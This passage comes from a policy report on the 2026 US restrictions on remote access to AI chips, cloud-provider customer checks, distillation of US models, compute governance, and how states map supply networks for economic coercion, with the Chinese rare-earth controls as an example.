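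The exception for recommender systems covers software that picks products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. Companies based in the United States have a separate exception, but they have to file monthly reports to use it (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Their exception applies only to the five-country requirement, so a US company with a data centre in Malaysia would still have to consider the other requirement before renting chips to a Chinese customer.

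"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure BIS already uses to decide which chips need a licence. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. These would cost about $28 million at $300,000 a server, the price used in earlier examples. Nvidia's newer B200 scores around two and a half times as much as the H100, so a data centre would reach the limit with about 300 of them.

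For comparison, the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 would have let buyers outside the arms-embargoed countries import up to 26.9 million units a year (about 1,700 H100s) without an individual licence, on the grounds that this was too little to pose a significant security risk. The 26.9 million figure comes from Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. BIS never enforced the framework, and the new rule formally removes most of it.

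The limit caps how much computing power customers can use at once, but not the total they use over time. A data centre could rent 750 H100s to a Chinese company for a year, or about 6.6 million hours of chip time, without reaching it. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reported in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that the model's final training run took 2.8 million hours on the H800, which calculates as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. A company could therefore do two training runs of that size in a year without the data centre needing a licence, although the strongest models of 2026 take far more computing power.

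It is less clear how BIS will add up the computing power. The total covers "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share work and copy data as one. Two linked sites that each rent out 400 H100s would together exceed the limit. But the summaries describe the customers differently. Morrison Foerster writes of compute provided to "companies" based in the restricted countries, while EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026) refers to access for "a company". If all such customers share one limit, ten small Chinese start-ups renting 80 H100s each would push a data centre over it, but if each has its own limit, none would come close. Morrison Foerster advises the industry to comment on both the limit and how the total is calculated.

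The rule also applies when the use of a chip changes. Suppose a data centre in Japan buys 1,000 H100s for local customers, and two years later leases them all to a Chinese company. The lease could need a licence even if the data centre has a new owner who had nothing to do with the original purchase. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid the rule either. US rules normally exempt foreign products with only a small share of American parts, but BIS has removed that exemption here.

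Data centres that were already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to keep serving those customers. Otherwise, they may "face future export restrictions". This threat would worry an operator that needs new chips every year much more than one that plans to run its current machines until they wear out.

### Who wrote the rule, and how others reacted

BIS normally drafts chip rules and then asks the State Department, the Treasury and the National Security Council for comments. This time BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the council. TechSpot reports that Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, called this unprecedented and took it as a sign that Commerce had resisted the rule to the end. Treasury Secretary Bessent had accused Commerce of holding up action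 on Megaspeed for months. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that President Trump acknowledged the dispute and suggested that Commerce Secretary Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

The dispute matters for enforcement because BIS, which may not have wanted the rule, will process the licences and investigate breaches. Its licensing staff were already stretched, and they will now receive new applications relating to five countries as well as those from data centres.

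Singapore's government said it was reviewing the rule, discussing its scope with Washington, and wanted legitimate companies to keep their access to advanced chips. Malaysia noted that it has required permits since July 2025 for US AI chips leaving or passing through the country. It was also checking whether chips imported by the company Speedmatrix had later left lawfully. Greg Poling of CSIS told CNA that it would become "progressively harder" for companies in the region to work with both the United States and China. EconoTimes describes the rule more narrowly, as a test for particular shipments and uses that leaves Southeast Asian firms free to do other business with China. Both could be right, since a firm might find it simpler to drop its Chinese customers than to document them.

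According to Stan, Commerce also said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that its possible responses include import restrictions, further licence requirements and additions to the Entity List.

### What the Remote Access Security Act would add

The new rule still requires a licence only when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. On its face, it does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, because those chips stay in the United States.

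The Remote Access Security Act would cover that case by letting BIS regulate access itself. The bill defines access as a foreign person's use of an item under US jurisdiction, through a network connection, from a different location than the item. The Commerce Secretary would first have to determine that the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. Even negligent access could count, which is a lower standard than the knowledge the November rule requires.

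The House passed an earlier version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler reintroduced the bill in April 2025, and the House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden have a companion bill, and the House version was still pending in the Senate in mid-November. McCormick argued that BIS had no authority to require a licence for remote access under existing law. The administration acted anyway, which may lead to a legal challenge, and Morrison Foerster already calls some of the rule's assertions about past rentals "contestable".

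Latham & Watkins points out that the bill would give BIS power without telling it what to restrict. BIS could apply that power to a few large AI customers or to many other kinds of controlled technology. The Senate text gives some guidance. It mentions training models that could help make weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or support abusive surveillance. The broad wording might be useful as the technology changes, but it would leave ordinary cloud companies unsure which customers they could serve without breaking the rules.

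A smaller bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). US banks already have to report suspicious payments, but cloud providers have no equally established channel for reporting suspicious activity in customers' accounts.

### What a cloud provider could check

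Suppose a data-centre company in Japan gets a request for 800 H100s from a games studio registered in Singapore. The order is above 12 million units, so the company has to find out who the studio is, who is behind it and what it does with the chips.

The provider can first check the studio's identity by asking for registration papers, confirming that the office exists, screening the studio and its directors against restricted-party lists, and checking whether the company paying the bill is the one that signed the contract. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, advises cloud companies to expect closer checks on customers and records of individual transactions. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, renting out 800 H100s would bring the provider about $1.2 million a month, which would easily cover a visit to the studio.

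Tracing the ultimate parent is harder. OFAC's 50 Percent Rule adds up shareholdings, while the November rule depends on where the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. If the studio belongs to a Singapore holding company owned by a group in Shenzhen, the order needs a licence. If a Chinese investor holds 30% and a dozen others share the rest, there may be no parent company. If a Hangzhou start-up moved its head office to Singapore but left its engineers behind, the provider would have to decide which address counts as its headquarters.

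The duty to investigate goes beyond the headquarters test. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), the rule requires "robust due diligence" into customers, including whether people in the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control them. As the Megaspeed case showed, a company register may not reveal such ownership or control.

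After the contract starts, the provider can monitor the account. Latham & Watkins suggests checking where users connect from, controlling who may log in and keeping logs for audit. If the games studio's staff all connect from Beijing during Chinese office hours, the provider should ask why. A connection that seems to come from Singapore is weaker evidence of where the user is, because common tools can disguise it.

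Some customers are cloud companies that rent the chips to others. According to ABC News, overseas data centres that serve companies in the restricted countries must identify their end users. A provider may have to rely on a reseller's list of end users, much as a chip maker relies on a distributor's statement about the end user. In January, BIS set a similar condition for H200 buyers in China, who must use "rigorous" customer checks to prevent remote access by unauthorised parties, according to the Federal Register.

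### Where machine learning could help

Machine learning could help trace companies' ultimate parents, much as it helps trace the owners of shell companies, but it would miss the same well-hidden owners.

Cloud providers have better data on how customers use the chips. Training a large model usually keeps thousands of chips working in step for weeks, with heavy traffic between them and little traffic to the outside. A model that serves the public is busier when its users are awake and receives many short requests. A classifier could learn these differences from power use and network traffic without reading the customer's data. It could then flag, for example, a games studio that appeared to be training a language model.

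Suppose a provider has 2,000 customers, of whom 20 secretly act for restricted companies. A classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others would produce 18 correct alerts and 99 false ones. About 15% of the alerts would be real, a far higher share than a bank gets when it screens payments. The provider could investigate all 117, starting with the customers who rent the most chips.

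These percentages are invented, and a real classifier could do much worse, particularly against customers who know which signals it uses. A lawful customer might also have good reasons to train models. The recommender exception makes the problem harder, because the provider would have to distinguish one kind of model from another to confirm that a Chinese shopping company uses its chips "exclusively" to recommend products. Recommender systems increasingly resemble language models, so power and traffic figures may not be enough to tell them apart, and few customers would let the provider inspect their code.

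Even a diligent provider would miss a lot. It cannot see what a customer rents from competitors, so it cannot tell whether the customer has rented 300 chips in each of several countries. Encryption can hide the data and the model. A log can show that someone used the studio's account, but it may not show who that person works for. BIS could find some of these cases by combining information from many providers, but it would first need a system for collecting it.

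Arnold is concerned that sanctions evaders will use networks of AI agents to run their schemes, and proposes "compute-KYC" in response. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are the identity checks that banks carry out on new clients. He wants governments to extend export controls and sanctions enforcement to companies that rent out computing infrastructure, and to require those companies to verify clients who rent enough capacity to run such networks. He also recommends liability standards for cloud providers.

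A check designed for the November rule would do little to catch evaders' AI agents. A server with eight H100s can run a capable open model, but it scores about 127,000 units, roughly 1% of the limit. To catch these agents, governments would have to check very small customers, many of them students and ordinary businesses. The Russian procurement manager in Anthropic's report rented no chips and simply used Claude, so only the model's provider was in a position to notice.

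### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions, saves the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

Chip controls do not cover a Chinese developer who uses this method to collect answers from a US model, because the chips that generate the answers stay in the United States with their lawful owner and only text crosses the border. A million answers of 1,000 words each come to about 1.3 billion tokens, the word fragments AI companies charge for. At an illustrative $15 per million tokens, they would cost about $20,000, less than the price of one H100.

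In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Distillation is not itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

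Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July, two months before the advisory. Distillation is a standard technique, but that defense does not address the complaint that the companies used it on someone else's model without permission.

Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped. One unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides have reason to prefer their own account, since US officials can explain Chinese progress without implying that chip controls failed, and Chinese developers want credit for their engineering.

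Distillation reduces the computing power a developer needs to reach a given level of capability, but the developer still needs chips to train the new model and run it for millions of users. Distillation also requires a stronger model to copy, so it is more useful for catching up than for getting ahead.

Any defence would therefore have to come mostly from the companies that sell access to models. They can verify customers, limit how many answers an account receives and look for groups of accounts whose questions seem designed to cover every subject. But the operator that Anthropic banned for reselling its models returned within days, and a reseller's traffic mixes many customers together. Strict limits would also hurt researchers and businesses that ask many questions for ordinary reasons.

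US export rules offer no fallback if a model itself gets out. The November rule rescinds the AI Diffusion Framework's control on model weights, the billions of numbers that a model learns in training.

### The argument for compute governance

Compute governance means overseeing AI by controlling or monitoring the computing power it needs. Supporters argue that chips are the easiest part of AI to govern because they are physical objects that only a few companies can make, while data and algorithms are easily copied. If advanced AI needs many chips, a government that knows where they are can tell who could build it and restrict those it distrusts.

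Chips can be counted at the factory. Nvidia knows how many it has sold, and software can check each chip's identity. The wide range of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate and the chips unaccounted for at Megaspeed show that leakage makes later counts much less reliable.

Better location checks could fix some of this, but they cannot show who is using a chip. The November rule tries to count customers as well as chips, so regulators will depend on the records of the private companies that rent chips out. IST similarly describes the change as a move from blocking shipments to managing how companies accumulate and use computing power over time.

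**The supply is concentrated.** Leakage does less to undermine this. Smuggled and rented chips, like lawful ones, mostly come from Nvidia and pass through a fairly small number of server makers. Companies near the top of the supply chain can therefore still question and refuse orders, as Supermicro's compliance staff tried to do. But concentration also makes a few failures matter a great deal. The Supermicro-linked and Megaspeed cases alone make up most of the known smuggling.

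China's own chipmaking is a more serious threat to the premise than leakage. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* notes that in September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, although US controls were meant to hold China at the less advanced 14 or 16 nanometres. One phone chip does not prove that SMIC can make AI processors cheaply or in large numbers, but any AI chip that China makes for itself is not covered by Nvidia's records or BIS's licences.

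**Advanced AI needs a lot of computing power.** Chip smuggling is good evidence for this. Chinese buyers have paid for chips without a warranty or a lawful supply of spare parts, and several people face prison for supplying them. Buyers and suppliers would hardly have taken these risks if better software could fully replace the chips.

The evidence against the premise concerns how much computing power developers need, and what kind. CSIS argues that the early controls underestimated how far developers could get by using large numbers of weaker chips, which is inefficient but works. Distillation further reduces the computing power needed. Developers also keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation, so a fixed limit becomes less effective over time. A data centre just under 12 million units will probably be able to train a better model in 2028 than it can now.

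How much leakage matters depends on the purpose of compute governance. A government that wants to slow a rival down can tolerate some. If smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, the controls had still denied it a good deal, and the smuggled chips were more expensive and harder to maintain. Compute governance can also mean enforcing a limit on everyone, such as an agreement that nobody may train a model above a certain size, and one large hidden cluster could be enough to defeat that. Epoch AI's list includes a Singapore cloud company with 10,000 allegedly smuggled H100s, about thirteen times the computing power at which the November rule begins to apply.

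### Do the controls speed up China's own chip production?

Critics of the controls argue that they will end the concentration of chip supply that compute governance depends on. A Chinese AI company that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei or another local supplier, and the extra sales pay for research and factories that improve the local chips. The United States would lose both the revenue and its knowledge of where the chips are.

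Rhodium Group's *All In* described the US decision to tighten export controls in October 2023 as a bet that time and innovation were on America's side, even as China sped up its efforts to replace US technology.

The return of H200 sales is a partial test of whether the controls are the main reason for China's push for its own technology. If they were, relaxing them should have slowed that push. Instead, Beijing held up imports of the chips, and IST saw no sign that the sales were affecting the push. IST also expects Beijing to keep its leverage, for example by letting companies import US chips only if they also buy Chinese ones.

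This is reasonable evidence that selling more chips to China now would not end the programme, but weaker evidence that the controls never encouraged it. After three years of restrictions, Chinese officials may have concluded that Washington could cut off supplies again at any time, and a few months of H200 sales would not change their minds. China had also been promoting its own chip industry for years before October 2022, so some of the growth would have happened without the controls, though nobody can observe how quickly.

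Leakage also complicates the critics' case. A Chinese company that smuggles or rents Nvidia chips needs fewer from Huawei, so closing the rental route would strengthen the incentive to build local chips, at least for companies that cannot get a licence. The November rule partly addresses this by making it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made by foreign manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC.

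The critics are right that chip controls increase demand for Chinese chips. Whether Chinese factories can meet that demand depends mainly on chipmaking machines, which the United States, the Netherlands and Japan also restrict. If those restrictions hold, Huawei may for years have more customers than it can supply. If China learns to make the machines, or continues to get enough of them from abroad, the chip controls will have given its manufacturers a protected market to grow in. Senators are considering a bill to make the Dutch and Japanese governments match US limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers, which suggests they think the present restrictions are too loose.

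## Economic coercion: mapping dependence and choosing pressure points

A government that controls something other countries need can refuse to sell it. The purpose may only be to keep the goods from a rival, as with the first US chip controls in 2022. The refusal is economic coercion when the government is trying to change another state's policy, usually with an offer to resume sales if that state gives way.

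Coercion and enforcement often involve the same rule. Agents who arrest a chip smuggler are enforcing an export restriction, while a president who offers to relax it in trade talks is using it to get something else. Ordinary trade policy also harms foreigners, but mostly as a side effect, as when a tariff meant to protect domestic steelmakers hurts foreign ones. In early 2025, the United States threatened Colombia with tariffs to make it accept military planes carrying deportees, a clear case of coercion mentioned in *Geoeconomic Pressure* (Clayton, Coppola and colleagues, 2025). Few cases are as clear, because governments often have several motives and announce the one that is easiest to defend.

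### States that control the hubs

The most influential account of this kind of power is Farrell and Newman's *Weaponised interdependence* (2019), which argues that international networks tend to grow around a few hubs because a service becomes more useful as more people join it. SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks, had about 500 users in 22 countries in 1977. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year.

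Banks built SWIFT to save money, but a state with legal power over such a hub can use it against others. The state can read what passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut an adversary off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorists' money, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks to comply with EU sanctions.

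A state that controls a network hub can disrupt trade between two other countries. This differs from a large economy's power to close its own market and a sole supplier's power over its customer. The state also needs suitable laws and agencies to use its control of the hub. The EU has SWIFT on its territory but no equivalent of OFAC, so it could use the network as a weapon only when its members agreed unanimously. The United States could collect information from the internet companies on its soil, but had no legal means of making them cut other countries off. Farrell and Newman also accept that some markets have no hub. Oil, for instance, has too many sellers for one state to control the trade.

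Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, thinks the idea is sound but says commentators now apply the word "weaponized" to almost anything. He also argues that hubs make coercion more common without making it more successful. US financial sanctions on Iran and Venezuela had brought no concessions when he wrote, although the threat of penalties on foreign companies had worked against European allies. Clumsy use can also cause unintended damage, and Drezner cites US measures that nearly bankrupted the Russian aluminium company Rusal and the Chinese telecoms company ZTE.

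Both accounts predict that overuse will drive others away from the hub, but they differ from later work on how far a target has to go. Drezner considered Russian, Chinese and European attempts to escape the dollar "fitful at best and feeble at worst", though a target may not need to replace the dollar completely.

### What a small alternative is worth

Maggiori (2026), in *Geoeconomic Pressure*, a set of slides on the project he shares with Clayton and colleagues, gives a simplified formula for the harm a state can do by withholding an input:

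power ∝ Ω × 1/(σ − 1) × −ln(1 − ω)

Here Ω is the share of the target's spending that goes to the input, and ω is the share of that spending that the coercing state controls. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily buyers can switch to something else. If σ rises from 2 to 5, power falls to a quarter of its previous level.

The last term rises steeply as the state's control of the supply approaches 100%. It is 0.7 when the state controls 50% of the supply, 1.9 at 85% and 3.0 at 95%. A state therefore loses almost as much power when its share falls from 95% to 85% as when it falls from 85% to 50%.

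*Geoeconomic pressure*, a plain-language brief on the research by Clayton, Coppola and colleagues, applies a fuller version of the model to Russia. Before it invaded Ukraine in 2022, Russia cut the share of its imported financial services that came from the United States and its allies from 94% to 84%. The brief estimates that this roughly halved those countries' financial power over Russia and helped to blunt the sanctions. The simplified formula, which uses only those two shares, gives a fall of about a third. On this view, the payment networks that Russia, China and India have built matter even though none of them could replace SWIFT.

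The formula describes whole sectors, but finding the one supplier whose loss would stop a rival's factories takes data on individual companies, and most of that data is secret.

### Rebuilding a supplier network from partial data

Mungo, Brintrup and colleagues (2023) found in *Reconstructing supply networks* that the main datasets of supplier links include fewer than 3 million of the world's roughly 300 million companies. Commercial databases mostly cover what companies disclose. The best records come from value-added tax returns, which can show nearly every sale between companies in a country, but tax offices rarely share them.

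Machine learning can fill some of the gaps. In link prediction, researchers train a classifier on pairs of companies whose relationship they know, using facts such as what the two companies make, how big they are and how far apart they are. They then use it to estimate whether other pairs trade with each other. As in the search for hidden owners, true matches are rare. In a country with 100,000 companies and 4 million supplier links, only about 0.04% of the possible links exist, so a program that always answered "no link" would be 99.96% accurate without finding any of them.

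The models also transfer poorly between datasets. Mungo and colleagues report that one model performed much worse on records from Ecuador than on FactSet, a commercial database. This matters for coercion because a government mapping a rival's suppliers would probably have to train its model on another country's data.

LLMs can add links between companies by extracting them from public text. *Reconstructing temporal multi-relational firm networks at scale using large language models* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to find suppliers, partners and owners on the archived websites of more than 21,000 companies connected with semiconductors. The resulting network linked just over 1,300 companies, about 6% of the pool, and overlapped with the commercial database S&P Capital IQ. Because this method relies on what companies publish, it will pick up those that advertise a famous customer but probably miss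 those that quietly supply a weapons maker.

Another approach is to simulate trade between artificial companies. In *Synthetic supply networks*, Ng, Mungo and colleagues (2026) generated 100,000 of them, with combined trade that matches Hungary's official figures for sales between industries. The network had 3.8 million links, close to the 4 million expected, but only 0.7% of the links ran in both directions, compared with 3% to 5% in real networks. The researchers used conventional statistics because they found that existing generative AI methods did not meet their needs. A synthetic network can help economists study how shocks spread, but it cannot identify real companies to target.

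### Losing one supplier

Suppose three companies each produce $100 million of goods a year, and each buys $1 million of magnets from the same foreign supplier. Companies A and B make motors and cannot work without magnets. Company C needs them for only some of its products and could still produce $70 million without them. If the supplier's government stops the exports, the result depends on whether anyone else can supply magnets:

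| Company | Normal output | No other supplier | Another supplier covers 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100m | $0 | $40m |
| B | $100m | $0 | $40m |
| C | $100m | $70m | $82m |
| Total | $300m | $70m | $162m |

Without a substitute, losing $3 million of magnets reduces output by $230 million. If another supplier can replace 40% of the magnets, the lost output falls to $138 million. If C then gave its share to A and B, each would have 60% of the magnets it needs, and the lost output would fall to $110 million. A simulation that does not let companies trade scarce goods in this way will overstate the harm.

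A full simulation then reduces what A and B can deliver to their own customers and what they order from their other suppliers, and repeats the calculation along the chain until output stops changing.

*Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks* (Diem, Borsos and colleagues, 2021) uses anonymised Hungarian tax data from 2017 to calculate how much of the country's output would be affected if any one of 91,595 companies disappeared and nobody replaced it. Losing any one of 32 companies would affect about 23% of output. Only 165 companies would affect more than 1%.

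The 32 companies included small ones as well as very large ones. About two thirds of them depended on one another so heavily that the failure of any one would stop the rest of that group, and the others supplied it. A government that looked only at a rival's biggest companies would miss some of the most damaging targets.

These figures depend on assumptions about which inputs companies can do without. Diem and colleagues treated physical goods as essential to manufacturers and services as less urgent. When they made every input essential, 66 companies each affected about 42% of output. When they made none essential, the group of extremely risky companies disappeared. They also assumed companies with a large market share are harder to replace. *Firm-level supply chains to minimize unemployment and economic losses* (2023) found Hungarian companies with almost 100% of sales in their narrow sector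 and treated them as virtually irreplaceable. But that share counts only sellers in the Hungarian data, so a customer might be able to import the same product.

The data also lack the names and cross-border links that a foreign government would need to plan coercion. They came from Hungary's own central bank and cover only trade within the country.

### What governments say they do

The best-documented US work is defensive. DARPA's *Resilient Supply-and-Demand Networks* describes a programme in which the US Defense Department's research agency aims to protect military supplies from accidents and deliberate disruption. Dewhurst (2024), the programme's manager, sets out the plan in *Resilient Supply and Demand Networks (RSDN)*. The teams would model global supply chains with large datasets, find weak links and run stress tests in both directions. A forward test starts with a shock and estimates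 the damage. A reverse test starts with the damage and searches for shocks that would cause it. An analyst who ran a reverse test on a rival's supply chains would get a list of pressure points, though the programme's published aims concern US supplies.

*Resilient Supply Demand Networks Panel* lists eight teams working on the project and names incomplete, fragmented data as a main obstacle. One contractor, the defence company RTX, claims that its $8 million contract will produce the first global stress-test framework for this purpose, according to I-Connect007's *RTX to Improve DoD Supply Chain Resilience* (2023). MITRE, a non-profit research contractor, claims in *Supply Chain Solutions* that its tool uses machine learning and simulation to show how shocks would affect US industries. Both claims are developers' descriptions of their own products, not test results.

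The Treasury, which would help to choose targets for financial pressure, has published less, and most of the AI uses it lists concern tax.

China's leaders have been open about the aim. In a 2020 speech later published in the Communist Party journal *Qiushi*, Xi Jinping called for making international production chains more dependent on China, so that China could deter foreigners from cutting off its supplies. China's export-licensing system could also have a kind of panopticon effect, showing officials who depends on what through paperwork alone. Its 2024 rules on graphite, for example, call for stricter reviews of who will use the goods and how. Officials may well analyse the applications with machine learning, but there is no public evidence that they do.

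The EU's main defence is its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a regulation in force since December 2023 that lets it respond to economic pressure with measures such as tariffs or limits on access to its market. A qualified majority of governments in the Council, meaning at least 15 of the 27 with 65% of the EU's population, must first agree that coercion is taking place. *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a paper from the European trade policy think tank GTPO, argues that political hesitation blocks the instrument at this step and proposes that the European Commission make the finding instead. Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026), in *Europe needs new trade tools*, likewise call the real constraint "political, not technical". Schaupp also wrote the GTPO paper, so this is largely one opinion, but it is plausible, because software that detected coercion sooner would help little if governments did not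 want to name the country responsible.

The Commission plans to present another instrument on 9 December 2026. It would let the Commission quickly restrict access to the EU market at signs of unfair competition, before completing an investigation, according to B.T.'s *EU-Kommission er snart klar med nyt handelsinstrument over for Kina* (2026). That would be trade policy, although Beijing has already threatened to retaliate, as Euronews' *China threatens retaliation as EU mulls trade “kill-switch”* (2026) reports.

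### China's rare-earth licences

In April 2025, after the United States imposed sweeping tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths. These include dysprosium and terbium, which manufacturers need to make strong magnets for electric vehicles, wind turbines and missiles. In October it added five more elements, along with some processing technology and battery materials. It also extended its rules to products made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does with chips. China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, according to the newsletter Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

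Beijing suspended the October measures for a year after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea. On 9 November 2026 it extended the pause to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April licences remain in force. A separate ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States is on hold until 27 January, though China still forbids exports of dual-use goods to the US military, according to the state-run Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

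The pressure seems to have worked, at least in part. The United States suspended the BIS Affiliates Rule in the same deal, and that suspension also ends on 10 January. But the Affiliates Rule and the October controls that China suspended were both only weeks old, so it is hard to tell from the deal which side had more leverage.

China could find this pressure point without AI because its dominance in rare earths was plain at least as early as 2010, when it withheld exports from Japan during a dispute. Drezner wrote that the 2010 episode weakened China's power to coerce in the long run, but the 2025 controls suggest the loss was small, since Beijing could still alarm manufacturers. By the formula above, China's power would fall by about 30% if other countries doubled their share of refining from 10% to 20%, though China would still control four fifths of the supply.

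### Chips as a bargaining tool

In 2025 the United States began to trade its chip controls for other things it wanted. When it let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again that summer, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the reversal was part of the negotiations over rare earths. Each government had found something the other needed. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) describes in theory how two countries can have substantial power over each other through different supply chains.

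Permission to buy chips is a weak bargaining tool if the other side does not want to buy them. When Washington later allowed sales of the more powerful H200, Beijing held up most of the imports. A threat to withdraw that permission would then have done China little harm in the short term, even if a model of Chinese demand had predicted otherwise.

The controls have been more effective as pressure on allies. Maggiori gives the example of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. The US government wanted it to stop selling them to China and threatened to apply the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology. ASML later told investors that its sales in China had fallen.

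There is no public evidence that an AI system helped choose either the rare-earth controls or the chip controls. Clayton and colleagues found that US export controls and sanctions concentrate on sectors where the target spends heavily and has few alternatives, but officials could have picked these sectors without a model, because the most advanced military technologies also tend to have few suppliers. Secret analysis may have played a part, but both choices would have been obvious to anyone who knew the industries.

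### Why harm does not predict concessions

A simulation estimates what a target would lose, but whether the target gives way also depends on how much it values what the other side is demanding and whether it expects further demands if it yields. A government might accept a $12 billion loss to avoid giving up a territorial claim, but not to keep a minor tariff. Drezner points out that states are most eager to sanction their adversaries, who are the least likely to concede because they expect more conflict.

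The loss from a cutoff shrinks as the target adapts. Suppose a cutoff would cost a country $2 billion a month. A simple model would predict a loss of $24 billion over a year. But if the country has four months' supply in its warehouses and can bring in a new supplier after ten months, the loss lasts six months and comes to $12 billion. A threat gives the target time to build up that stock, so repeated threats make the next cutoff less effective.

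LLMs have been more useful for studying these reactions than for predicting them. Clayton and colleagues used open models to read companies' earnings calls and analysts' reports, flag those that mentioned economic pressure, and answer about 55 questions on each. By May 2026 the project covered 1.2 million documents. Chinese companies that had lost access to US chips reported buying from Samsung and other East Asian suppliers, and investing in domestic replacements. In *Discussion*, a conference response to Clayton and colleagues' paper, Pflueger (2026) notes that export controls lead targeted companies to do more research and development, whereas sanctions mainly lead them to rearrange their supply chains.

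The error in the models' answers was similar to that of respected surveys, and switching models changed the results more than rewording the questions did. A bigger concern is that the companies may not have been candid. A Chinese executive who announces investment in domestic chips is saying what the government wants to hear, so the calls may exaggerate how quickly China is replacing US technology.

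Targets can also retaliate, as China did by restricting rare earth exports. A model of China's dependence on US chips would not have shown this risk unless it also covered US dependence on Chinese magnets. Retaliation is a political choice, so even a complete map of trade would show only how China could retaliate, not whether it would.

Models also have little data for learning to predict concessions. Clayton and colleagues note that many threats are never carried out because the target complies, and that these leave little visible evidence. The public record therefore overrepresents threats that failed.
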